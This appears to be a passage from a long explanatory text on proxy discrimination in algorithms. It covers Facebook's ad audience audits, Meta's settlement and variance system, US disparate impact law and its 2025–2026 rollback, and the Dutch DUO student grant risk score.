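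Jinyan Zang repeated the race test in January 2020 and January 2021 for *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* (*Technology Science*, 2021). Zang compared each audience with a sample of a million Black and a million white North Carolina voters. For example, the 2021 Lookalike audience built from Black voters shared 139,000 reachable users with the Black half of the sample and 17,000 with the white half, so 89 percent of the overlap was Black. If the tool had selected users without regard to race, that share would have been about 50 percent. To test for bias towards Asian voters, Zang used a smaller sample with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white voters, so the neutral share was about 33 percent.

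The table shows the share of each overlap that belonged to the same group as the source list. The 2019 figures are converted from Sapiezynski and colleagues' results, on the assumption that Facebook could reach equal numbers of Black and white reference voters.

| Source list | Neutral score | Lookalike 2019 | Special Ad 2019 | Lookalike 2020 | Special Ad 2020 | Lookalike 2021 | Special Ad 2021 |
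|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 50% | 79% | 84% | 83% | 83% | 89% | 76% |
| White voters | 50% | 71% | 77% | 73% | 83% | 71% | 81% |
| Asian voters | 33% | – | – | 51% | 44% | 68% | 36% |

For white voters, the Special Ad tool, which doesn't use sensitive inputs, was more skewed than the original tool every time. For Black voters, it was less skewed than the original only in 2021. The Asian list is an exception, because by 2021 the Special Ad tool had almost stopped favouring Asian voters, while the original favoured them more than before. Results for Hispanic voters were erratic. A list of people with common Hispanic names produced a Special Ad audience whose overlap was 47 percent Hispanic in 2020 and 82 percent in 2021, where 50 percent would be neutral.

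Zang also made the lists more distinctive by choosing voters whose names were typical of their race, who lived in postcodes where their group was concentrated, or both, which generally made the skew stronger. With lists of Black voters, the Special Ad overlap reached 97 percent Black in 2020 and 89 percent in 2021. The new tool ignored postcodes, but people in segregated areas probably differ in other ways that it could still detect.

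Both studies describe only the part of each audience that appeared in one state's voter records. Most of the 2.3 million people were not in those records, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call their racial results suggestive rather than conclusive for the audience as a whole. Facebook's estimates are also rounded, which matters most for small groups. The overlap for one of Zang's Lookalike audiences was estimated to be 100 percent Asian, but rounding may have hidden a few Black or white voters.

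### Why removing the inputs changed so little

Behaviour on the platform carries much of the same information as the inputs Facebook removed. Suppose that 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men have a certain habit, such as following a particular kind of page. Guessing a user's gender from that habit alone would be right 55 percent of the time. With 100 such independent habits, a simple count would give the right answer about 84 percent of the time, and with 400, about 98 percent. Real habits overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but Facebook has a great many to draw on.

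Zang cites research showing that racial groups in the United States tend to visit different websites, follow different accounts and use different devices. On average, 91 percent of a white American's social network is white, and 83 percent of a Black American's is Black. According to the Justice Department, Facebook's advertising system also uses information about a user's friends, including their sex, group memberships and online activity. If the look-alike algorithm uses such data, it could infer a user's race or gender even when the user's own profile doesn't reveal it, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Nobody outside the company knows which inputs the algorithm uses, so the studies cannot separate the effect of friends from that of browsing or location.

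The algorithm can pick up on gender or race without being told to, because its task is to distinguish people on the list from everyone else. 10,000 women chosen at random from New York's voters have little in common except their sex, their state and being registered to vote, so whatever distinguishes them from other users is likely to be a proxy for one of these. Zang adds in a summary for Brookings, *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook*, that a large dataset usually allows many different models that perform about equally well. A designer who forbids one may get another that makes much the same choices.

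Lists this uniform show how much skew the tools can produce. An ordinary customer list would probably produce less, because its members are more varied and also share an interest in the product, which the algorithm can match too. But the employee list shows that a realistic source can still produce a large skew.

The two studies show that deleting a few fields may not remove the skew from a system trained on rich behavioural data. They do not show that optimizing for accuracy widened whom the tool targeted, because neither tested whether the sensitive inputs had made the original tool more accurate, for example by comparing how many people in each audience responded to an ad. Unlike in fraud detection or policing, the people harmed here are those the system leaves out, because they never learn about the flat or job being advertised.

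### The 2022 settlement

Sapiezynski and colleagues thought Facebook had probably done what it promised in the 2019 agreement. The Justice Department nevertheless cited their 99 and 95 percent figures for the all-male list when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in June 2022. The department also alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected characteristics from the inputs would not be enough. No court ruled on that allegation, because the two sides announced a settlement the day the department sued.

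Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022 and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022). It also had to build a system to reduce differences by sex and race between the people an advertiser targets and those who see the ad. These differences can be large. When Sapiezynski and colleagues showed three job ads to one Special Ad audience built from random users, men made up 54 percent of those who saw a generic ad, 66 percent of those who saw an ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 28 percent of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs.

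Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023 (Inman, 2023) and later extended it to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the system first calculates each group's share of all the ads Meta has recently shown to the targeted users. It then compares this with the group's share of the times Meta has shown the ad in question, adds up the differences across groups and halves the total. If men saw 50 percent of the recent ads but 40 percent of the showings of this ad, and women saw the rest, the result is 10 percent, meaning that a tenth of this ad's showings would have to move from women to men.

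Meta then adjusts the advertiser's bids, raising them for users likely to reduce the gap and lowering them for others. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7 percent must have a gap of no more than 10 percent by sex, and 81 percent must meet the same limit by race. Users state their own gender, but Meta estimates race from surname and postcode to check for racial gaps, although Facebook agreed in 2019 to ignore postcodes when choosing an audience.

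The system could not have corrected the skew in Special Ad Audiences, because it compares each ad's delivery with the audience the advertiser chose. If men normally receive 95 percent of the ads shown to that audience, an ad that follows the same pattern has no gap. Ending the tool for housing ads addressed the skew in the audience itself.

Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without Meta's system. The system reduced the gaps, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. The researchers also found weaknesses in the system's targets. The targets count showings rather than people, so Meta can close a gap by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. Meta can also close a gap by reaching fewer people in the favoured group. If an ad aimed equally at both sexes reaches 1,000 men and 500 women, it could pass by reaching 500 of each, without reaching any more women. Imana and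 colleagues tested an alternative that split the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta paid for the reviews and supplied the data, and Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024. Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system.

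## United States law on features that stand in for protected traits

Facebook settled the lawsuits over its look-alike audiences, so they produced no ruling on whether an algorithm breaks the law when it reconstructs gender or race from other data. American courts have two theories of discrimination: disparate treatment, which depends on the decision-maker's reasons, and disparate impact, which depends on the results. Disparate impact fits a classifier trained for accuracy better, because its designers may have no wish to discriminate and may not know which features reveal gender or race. However, federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025.

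### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It includes choosing a neutral-looking feature to disguise the discrimination. When mid-twentieth-century laws barred banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black districts instead, a practice called redlining.

A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer had required a high-school diploma that had little relevance to the jobs. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) sets out the stages of a claim. The plaintiff must first show that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The defendant must then show that the practice has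 a legitimate purpose rooted in business necessity. The plaintiff can still win if there is a less discriminatory way to achieve that purpose. European law has a comparable theory called indirect discrimination.

Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* says that minimising credit risk counts as a legitimate need, so a lender that is sued can defend a feature by showing that it improves predictions of default. The lender can also reject an alternative model that predicts less well. But this evidence only measures how well predictions match the label. The 22 extra features in the health-programme study would probably have passed this test because they helped to predict spending, yet they made the list worse at finding sick patients.

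### How an accurate model comes to use a proxy

Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" more narrowly, for cases where a neutral practice harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. This happens when the firm wants to exclude the group. It also happens when the protected trait predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know and no other available data captures it more directly.

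Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for Black Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants carry a variant and have a 30 percent chance of a claim, while everyone else has a 5 percent chance.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Average chance of a claim |
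|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Facebook group | 40 | 60 | 15% |
| Other applicants | 60 | 9,840 | 5.2% |

Membership nearly triples the predicted risk, so a model trained on claims will use it, even if nobody at the company has thought about genes. If the insurer added genetic test results, membership would no longer help predict claims, because carriers in the group file claims at the same rate as carriers outside it. If the insurer added race instead, membership would still help. By this definition, the insurer discriminates by proxy against carriers, while the harm to Black applicants is an ordinary disparate impact.

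The proxy also changes who pays more. The insurer would charge the 100 carriers more if it used test results, but by using group membership it charges 40 carriers and 60 non-carriers more. Some of those 60 probably joined the group because a relative is a carrier.

Prince and Schwarcz call this outcome "virtually inevitable" whenever the law forbids using a trait whose predictive power other data cannot capture more directly. Without genetic tests or family history, a model can use television viewing, spending or location instead, and these substitutes improve as the data grow. They argue this from how training works and offer no experiment to support it. The Facebook audits are consistent with their argument, but it applies only where the data contain good proxies, and the COMPAS records, for instance, do not.

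How persistent proxy discrimination is depends on why the protected trait predicts the outcome. In one form, called causal proxy discrimination, the trait itself produces the outcome. For example, people with enough repeats in the gene for Huntington's disease almost always develop it, so a model without genetic test results could use family history or visits to a support group's website instead. These substitutes are imprecise, since a person with one affected parent has only a 50 percent chance of inheriting the expanded gene.

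In opaque proxy discrimination, a protected trait correlates with something the firm cannot yet identify or measure. For example, young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and how carefully someone drives is hard to record. A model that isn't given the driver's sex can therefore become more accurate by using features that predict sex.

In the indirect kind, the firm could measure the real cause but has not. If a job suits tall people and the employer has no record of applicants' heights, a model might use their Netflix habits to infer their sex, and from that, their height.

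Real traits often combine all three kinds. Women live longer partly because of hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because of habits, such as smoking, that an insurer could ask about. Prince and Schwarcz concede that in practice it is immensely difficult to tell which kind a given model exhibits.

They expect little from banning obvious proxies or from ordinary disparate impact claims. One alternative they offer is to forbid all distinctions except those on an approved list. The Affordable Care Act already does this for health insurance premiums, which insurers may vary only by area, age, smoking and whether a plan covers a family. Regulators could also make firms collect and disclose data on protected traits, gather more direct measures of what the firms care about, or show a plausible causal link between each feature and the outcome.

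Another proposal is a statistical correction that isolates the predictive power of the permitted features. In the insurance example, designers could train the model with the genetic results included, so that it gave membership no weight, then price every policy as if the applicant had an average chance of being a carrier. Every applicant's predicted chance of a claim would then be 5.25 percent. But the insurer would have to collect the genetic information it is not supposed to act on.

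### Intent, prediction and better data

Unlike disparate treatment, this definition covers a firm that doesn't know what its model is doing. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing a man because his pension was close to vesting was not in itself age discrimination, even though long-serving employees tend to be older. It would have been if the employer had targeted people near their pensions on the assumption that they were old. A training algorithm uses the correlation without any such assumption.

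If the firm later learns that its model discriminates and keeps using it, Prince and Schwarcz treat the discrimination as potentially intentional. Courts may require more than knowledge. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans that legislators knew would mostly benefit men, because they had not adopted it for that reason. By that standard, a public agency could keep a model for its accuracy even after an audit showed that it tracks race.

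An analyst can test whether a feature is predictive in its own right by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the feature still helps predict the outcome. Critics allege that insurers use credit scores as a proxy for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz cite evidence that the scores reflect how careful policyholders are. If so, the scores should still predict claims after the analyst accounts for race and income. But many features will lose only some of their predictive power. A definition that applies when a feature is useful "at least in part" because of a protected trait could cover a score that loses a twentieth of its weight.

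The check also depends on an accurate label. In the earlier example of two districts, residents offend equally but police catch different shares of offences. If race predicts arrests only because more Black people live in the heavily policed district, the district will predict arrests just as well after the model controls for race. The result is then ordinary disparate impact, not proxy discrimination, even though the list has shifted towards residents of the heavily policed district.

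Better data can make some proxies unnecessary. An insurer that records sudden braking has less reason to infer a driver's sex, and an employer that knows applicants' heights has no reason to infer them from sex. Better data doesn't help in this way with Huntington's disease, because the gene itself causes the disease. A new measure may also reveal the protected trait. Prince and Schwarcz suggest estimating height from recent clothing purchases without relying on sex, but those purchases would usually reveal sex too.

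Fagan argues that designers should drop any proxy they can remove without losing accuracy. In his example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Lending law forbids refusing credit because of marital status. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation in default and the other two features explain none. The statistician then finds that military service, which is unrelated to marital status, predicts default just as well, so the bank can use it in place of the two proxies.

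The example cannot work as described. If marital status alone explains all the variation in default, anything else that explains all of it must vary with marital status. A forbidden trait can be replaced without losing accuracy only if other features carry the same information. Otherwise, removing every proxy lowers accuracy, and someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap a model's total proxy power, which is the degree to which its features together stand in for protected traits.

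### Tests for proxy use and proxy capacity

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) turn the idea into something an auditor can look for in a program's code. They search for an intermediate calculation whose result is strongly associated with the protected trait and influences the program's output.

They illustrate this with a bank in a segregated city. If the bank lends only in postcodes where most residents are white, the postcode calculation reveals race and determines the decision, so both conditions hold. If it lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode, the calculation influences the decision but is not associated with race. A third, devious bank favours white postcodes but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Overall, its offers show no association with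 race, just like those of the innocent second bank. An auditor who sees only the offers would struggle to tell these two banks apart, but one who can read the code can find the calculation that separates white postcodes from Black ones.

Datta and colleagues count a calculation as a proxy for race only if each can be predicted from the other. Otherwise almost any model with many inputs would fail their test, because its inputs taken together can usually predict race. They also don't treat every use of a proxy as discrimination. A person judges whether each use is acceptable, for instance because the business needs it.

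Tschantz compares Datta and colleagues' definition, which treats association and influence as separate facts, with Prince and Schwarcz's, which requires the association to be the reason for the influence. Suppose an insurer charges more in a flood zone where nearly all of a city's Black residents and few other people live. Datta and colleagues' method would flag the zone for human judgement. Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination, because the zone predicts flood damage regardless of who lives there.

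Tschantz also distinguishes between a model using a proxy because it correlates with the protected trait and using it because the designers withheld the trait. Some training methods, such as ridge regression, spread weight across all correlated features, so they would use the proxy even if they also had the trait. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to several related concerns and has no single clear definition.

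*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tests only for capacity, which is how much a feature reveals about group membership. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths, and calculates the group's share of the people in each. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold. An average across all values can miss a small region where the group is concentrated. In one simulation, the group made up 20 percent of the population but 91 percent of the people in one region of a feature. The feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02, and its AUC for membership was 0.52, barely better than chance.

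Setting the threshold at 95 percent for every group sounds even-handed, but it demands far stronger evidence for small groups. The calculation uses odds, the chance that a person belongs to the group divided by the chance that they do not:

odds after seeing the feature = *B* × odds before seeing it.

*B*, the Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence as the share of group members who have the value in question divided by the share of outsiders who have it. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the group is half the population, the odds start at 1, so *B* must be 19 to reach that probability. If the group is 3 percent, the odds start at 3/97, so *B* must be 19 × 97/3, or about 614. If it is 80 percent, they start at 4, so *B* need only be 4.75.

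Suppose that half the members of a group in a town of 10,000 shop at one store. If the group has 5,000 members, the store reaches the 95 percent threshold as long as no more than about 131 of the 5,000 nonmembers shop there. If the group has 300 members, the limit is 7 of the 9,700 nonmembers. A fixed threshold would therefore overlook many features that reveal membership in a small minority.

Sharma instead fixes *B* and calculates a separate threshold for each group. If π is the group's share of the population, the threshold is

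*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

When *B* is 19, a person with the revealing value has a 95 percent chance of belonging to the group if the group makes up half the population, but only a 37 percent chance if it makes up 3 percent. In the second case, most people with that value are outside the group, so a model that penalises the value will affect more non-members than members.

The lender chooses *B*, and that choice can determine whether the test flags a feature as a proxy. In Californian census data, people recorded as "some other race alone" made up 11.7 percent of the records but at least 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma. Sharma's test flagged education as a proxy with *B* at 3, where the threshold for the group's share is 28 percent. With *B* at 19, the threshold would be 72 percent and education would pass. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting high incomes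 from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma's alternative adjusts each person's education value using their other features, so that it reveals less about race. At three settings, one version of this method kept between 51 and 89 percent of the accuracy that education had added.

A larger limitation is that the test examines one feature at a time. Each of the slightly gendered habits in the earlier Facebook example has a Bayes factor of only 1.2 and would pass at any plausible threshold, but a hundred of them together reveal most people's gender. Sharma acknowledges this gap and points to disparate impact tests as the usual way to deal with it.

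The table shows what each approach requires. It includes the policy that the federal employment commission had for bringing disparate impact cases, as Tschantz interpreted it in 2022.

| | Feature reveals the trait | Feature affects the output | It is useful because it reveals the trait | The group fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Yes | – | – | – |
| Datta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – |
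| Employment commission | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The federal retreat since April 2025

None of these tests has legal force, and federal agencies have moved towards a definition that depends on intent. On April 23, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed them to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.

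In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against "unlawful proxies". It meant neutral criteria that an organisation selects because they correlate with a protected trait, or applies in order to favour or disfavour a group. The department's examples mostly concern efforts to help minorities, such as asking job applicants about their "lived experience" or recruiting in areas chosen for their racial make-up. In December 2025 the department repealed its disparate impact regulations for recipients of federal money, which include many police forces.

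Lending has seen the most explicit change. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Act, called Regulation B, which had recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test" since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on July 21. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

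Using a proxy can still break the lending rules, but under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. This excludes Prince and Schwarcz's central case, in which a model learns to use a proxy that nobody intended. Husch Blackwell notes that lenders may still analyse their models for proxies and monitor outcomes. Lenders that do so have little official guidance on how strong an association between a feature and a protected trait is too strong.

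Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that this was the second such suit.

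### Statutes, court rulings and state law

Agencies can stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, but they cannot repeal it everywhere. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The new lending rule does not change housing law or state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Workers and tenants can therefore still sue, but without federal help and usually without access to the model.

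In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability, and that employers using it had rejected him more than 100 times. A federal judge in California allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed in 2024, and in May 2025 let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither preliminary ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

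California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. Using that feature means judging people partly by what other students did, and it could well have improved predictions of default. State law thus applies to a kind of model that the CFPB no longer believes federal lending law covers.

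### Proxies after the 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions. Universities may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, but the Court added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan explains that universities may also recruit using neutral features that correlate with race, such as family income or speaking several languages, as long as they don't use these features to select by race.

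It is hard to prove why a decision-maker uses a feature that stands in for a protected trait. In one of Fagan's examples, a college disfavours applicants who combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering, knowing that many of them are East Asian. Whether this is lawful depends on the admissions committee's purpose, which can't be determined from the admissions data. As a reform, Fagan proposes largely setting purpose aside and asking whether another method could achieve the same lawful goal using features that stand in less strongly for the protected trait.

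Federal appeals courts have so far allowed some neutral plans that officials adopted with diversity in mind. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit upheld a Virginia school's decision to drop its entrance exam and reserve seats for top students from each middle school, although the Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. Later that year, after the Harvard ruling, the First Circuit upheld a Boston plan that allocated seats at selective schools partly by zip code. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The Justice Department's guidance is stricter about choosing places for their racial composition.

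A designer who tries to remove a racial proxy faces a related risk, because the repair takes account of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates passed. The Court held that an employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that keeping the results would expose it to disparate impact liability. Changing a model before anyone has received a score differs from throwing out results, and a designer can do it without using race in individual decisions. But Sharma warns that it is unsettled whether the law permits using demographic data even during development.

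### People targeted for their associations

American law protects some people from discrimination based on their relationships, but only if the other person's protected trait is the reason. In *Holcomb v. Iona College* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed a white basketball coach to sue over his claim that he was fired because his wife was Black. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to reject a qualified person because they know that a relative or associate of that person has a disability. Federal law on genetic discrimination covers an applicant's own genetic test results as well as family members' test results and illnesses.

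Lending law is unusually explicit about association. The official commentary on Regulation B extends the protected traits to those of people an applicant associates with, so a lender may not refuse someone because of their neighbours' race or their business dealings with members of a religion. The CFPB's summary of its 2026 changes does not mention this definition, but the definition probably offers less protection than it once did because the bureau now requires intent. A lender that scores applicants by their contacts' repayment records, and so disadvantages people with many Black friends, could answer that it was interested only in repayment.

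Someone whom a model flags merely for knowing a debtor, a suspect or a fraudster has no claim under these laws, because being any of those is not a protected trait. The Constitution gives limited protection against the government. The First Amendment protects membership of political and religious groups, and in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender did not let police search a customer just for being there, since being near a suspect did not amount to probable cause. That rule governs searches and arrests, and does not stop a police force from using the same connection to raise a person's score or add a name to a list.

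## Dutch student grant checks based on three neutral features

A system can single out a protected group using very few features. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO scored students on three features to help decide whom to check for misuse of a grant. None of these features recorded where a student's family came from, yet in 2014 the agency chose students with a non-European migration background for home visits at about six times the rate of students of Dutch origin.

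The grant is larger for students who live away from their parents. In 2024, a vocational student living away from home received €296.51 a month and one living at home received €90.85, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*. The stated target of the checks was students who claimed the larger grant but lived at home.

### How the score worked

This account of the score's history comes mainly from *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice", 2024), a report DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. In 2009 DUO's predecessor began a pilot with welfare investigators in the Twente region. Officials proposed warning signs, the investigators checked students who showed them, and the officials refined the list. The officials relied on experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students, such as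 two families whose children had each registered at the other's address. In 2010 DUO set the weights using data on 934 students. Nobody now knows how it chose those students, and the surviving spreadsheet is missing some of its formulas.

The result was a fixed formula:

score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃).

*R*₁ depended on the type of education and was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. *R*₂ came from a table that combined the student's age with the distance between the student's and parents' postcodes. Younger students and those closer to their parents got more points. *R*₃ was an adjustment based on the student's age when leaving home and when registering at the current address.

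Scores ran from 0 to 180, with thresholds of 60 for "high" risk and 80 for "very high" (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). A student with 60 points before the multiplication would therefore be rated average risk at university, with a score of 48, but high risk in lower vocational education, with a score of 72.

### Whom staff chose to visit

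DUO's staff received a list of students for each region, with names, addresses and scores. They generally worked down from the highest score, but had instructions to skip some students and look harder at others. They left out couples, single parents and people in student houses. Inspectors had checked 366 students in student houses in Groningen in 2013 and found little misuse, and such visits were also practically and legally difficult. Reasons to choose a student included an address near their parents, a home with less than 12 square metres per resident, and a journey of more than an hour and a half to college. Living with relatives could also move a student up the list.

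Outside firms made the visits, and DUO then decided whether the student had misused the grant. A change in the law had lowered the burden of proof and allowed DUO to impose fines as well as reclaim money. A few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough for a finding of misuse, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

The instructions meant that distance counted twice. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. For other students within a kilometre of their parents, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. Algorithm Audit thinks the instructions probably caused the difference.

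### Measuring migration background

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that 367 of 376 students (97.6 percent) whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of those DUO checked, and DUO could not determine how typical these students were because it held no data on migration background. The consultancy PwC tried to estimate the disparity from the make-up of postcode areas but reached no firm conclusion. Algorithm Audit rejected that method because students may differ a great deal from their neighbours.

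Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had data on where students and their parents were born. In May 2024 it supplied counts for 1,401 groups, such as students at each level of education or distance from their parents. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and released no data about individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these counts to follow students through each stage of the process. In this analysis, students have a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

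The best data are for 2014, the last year in which all types of student could start claiming the grant. Of the 248,650 recipients, 22 percent had a non-European migration background and 72 percent were of Dutch origin. The percentages below are calculated from the audit's counts and ratios.

| Share of each group in 2014 | Non-European background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high or very high risk | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
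| Chosen for a visit | 3.25% | 0.52% | 6.2 |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 1.31% | 0.44% | 3.0 |

Most of the disparity arose after the scoring. Among students rated high or very high risk, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. If staff had chosen as many students from each risk group (high, low and unknown) as they did, but at random within each group, about 32 percent of those chosen would have had a non-European background, based on the audit's counts, or 38 percent if every high-risk choice had come from the top category. The actual share was 63 percent. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual staff were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose at this stage, and staff could see students' names.

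The role of staff is even clearer in the 2019 data. By then most recipients were vocational students, because the state had abolished the grant for new students in higher education. The score put students with a non-European background in the high-risk categories 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, yet staff chose them 3.6 times as often.

The group averages hide a difference between migrants and their children. DUO often didn't know where the parents of refugees and other migrants lived, so it classed these students' risk as unknown and rarely checked them. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants had no such protection, and in 2014 they made up 12.5 percent of recipients but 32.5 percent of those rated very high risk.

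### More findings of misuse in one group

DUO found misuse by 1,240 of the 2,810 students it visited in 2014, and 86 percent of those 1,240 had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking of students with that background. Its figures also imply that DUO found misuse in about 60 percent of its visits to these students and 16 percent of its visits to everyone else. Extra checks explain the higher number of findings but not the higher rate per visit.

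An agency interested only in precision could have taken those figures as a reason to visit even more students from the first group. Misuse may have been more common in that group, or staff may have had better grounds for suspecting the students they chose from it. DUO may also have been more inclined to conclude that these students had misused the grant. Algorithm Audit could not separate these explanations, because it could not examine the visits themselves and the random samples were too small to compare misuse between the groups.

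The findings are a doubtful label in any case. According to the journalists' figures, about one in five of more than 6,000 objections to DUO succeeded, and students won a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases. In 2014, students with a non-European background lodged 85 percent of objections, and DUO upheld objections at the same rate regardless of origin. That suggests equal treatment at this stage, although DUO was reviewing its own decisions.

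### Why distance worked as a proxy

DUO used distance because it reasoned, plausibly, that a student registered a few streets from home was more likely to actually be living at home than one registered on the other side of the country. The random samples of 2014 and 2017 give this some support, since misuse differed significantly between some distance categories.

Distance also correlates with origin, because students with a non-European background more often live near their parents after leaving home. In 2014 they made up 42 percent of students living up to a kilometre from their parents but in a different postcode, and 11 percent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Selecting students for checks by distance also targeted many who really had moved out. The random sample for 2014 gave an estimated misuse rate of 3.6 percent among all recipients. Even if the rate had been three times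 as high among students living near their parents, about nine in ten of them would have been entitled to the grant.

Type of education predicted origin even better. Students with a non-European background made up 63 percent of recipients in lower vocational education and 13 percent of those at university. Age partly offset the other two features, because these students made up 43 percent of recipients aged 25 and over, and the formula gave older students fewer points.

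Algorithm Audit attributes the disparity in scores to both education and distance and does not rank them. Distance probably contributed more. Type of education was the stronger proxy, but it could change a score by a factor of only 1.5, while students living within a kilometre of their parents averaged about three times the usual score. Within lower vocational education, however, distance was barely related to background. The share with a non-European background was 57.5 percent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5 percent among those living furthest away.

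### Searching for clusters without demographic data

Few auditors can ask a statistics office for help, and European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work for Algorithm Audit, therefore tested whether searching for unusual clusters would have found the disadvantaged students without such data.

Their method starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which DUO's high-risk ratings vary most and splits it in two by grouping students with similar features, until any further split would make a cluster too small. The researchers used 80 percent of the data to form the clusters and the other 20 percent to test whether the ratings really differed between them. Without that separation, a search through many possible groups could easily turn up differences due to chance.

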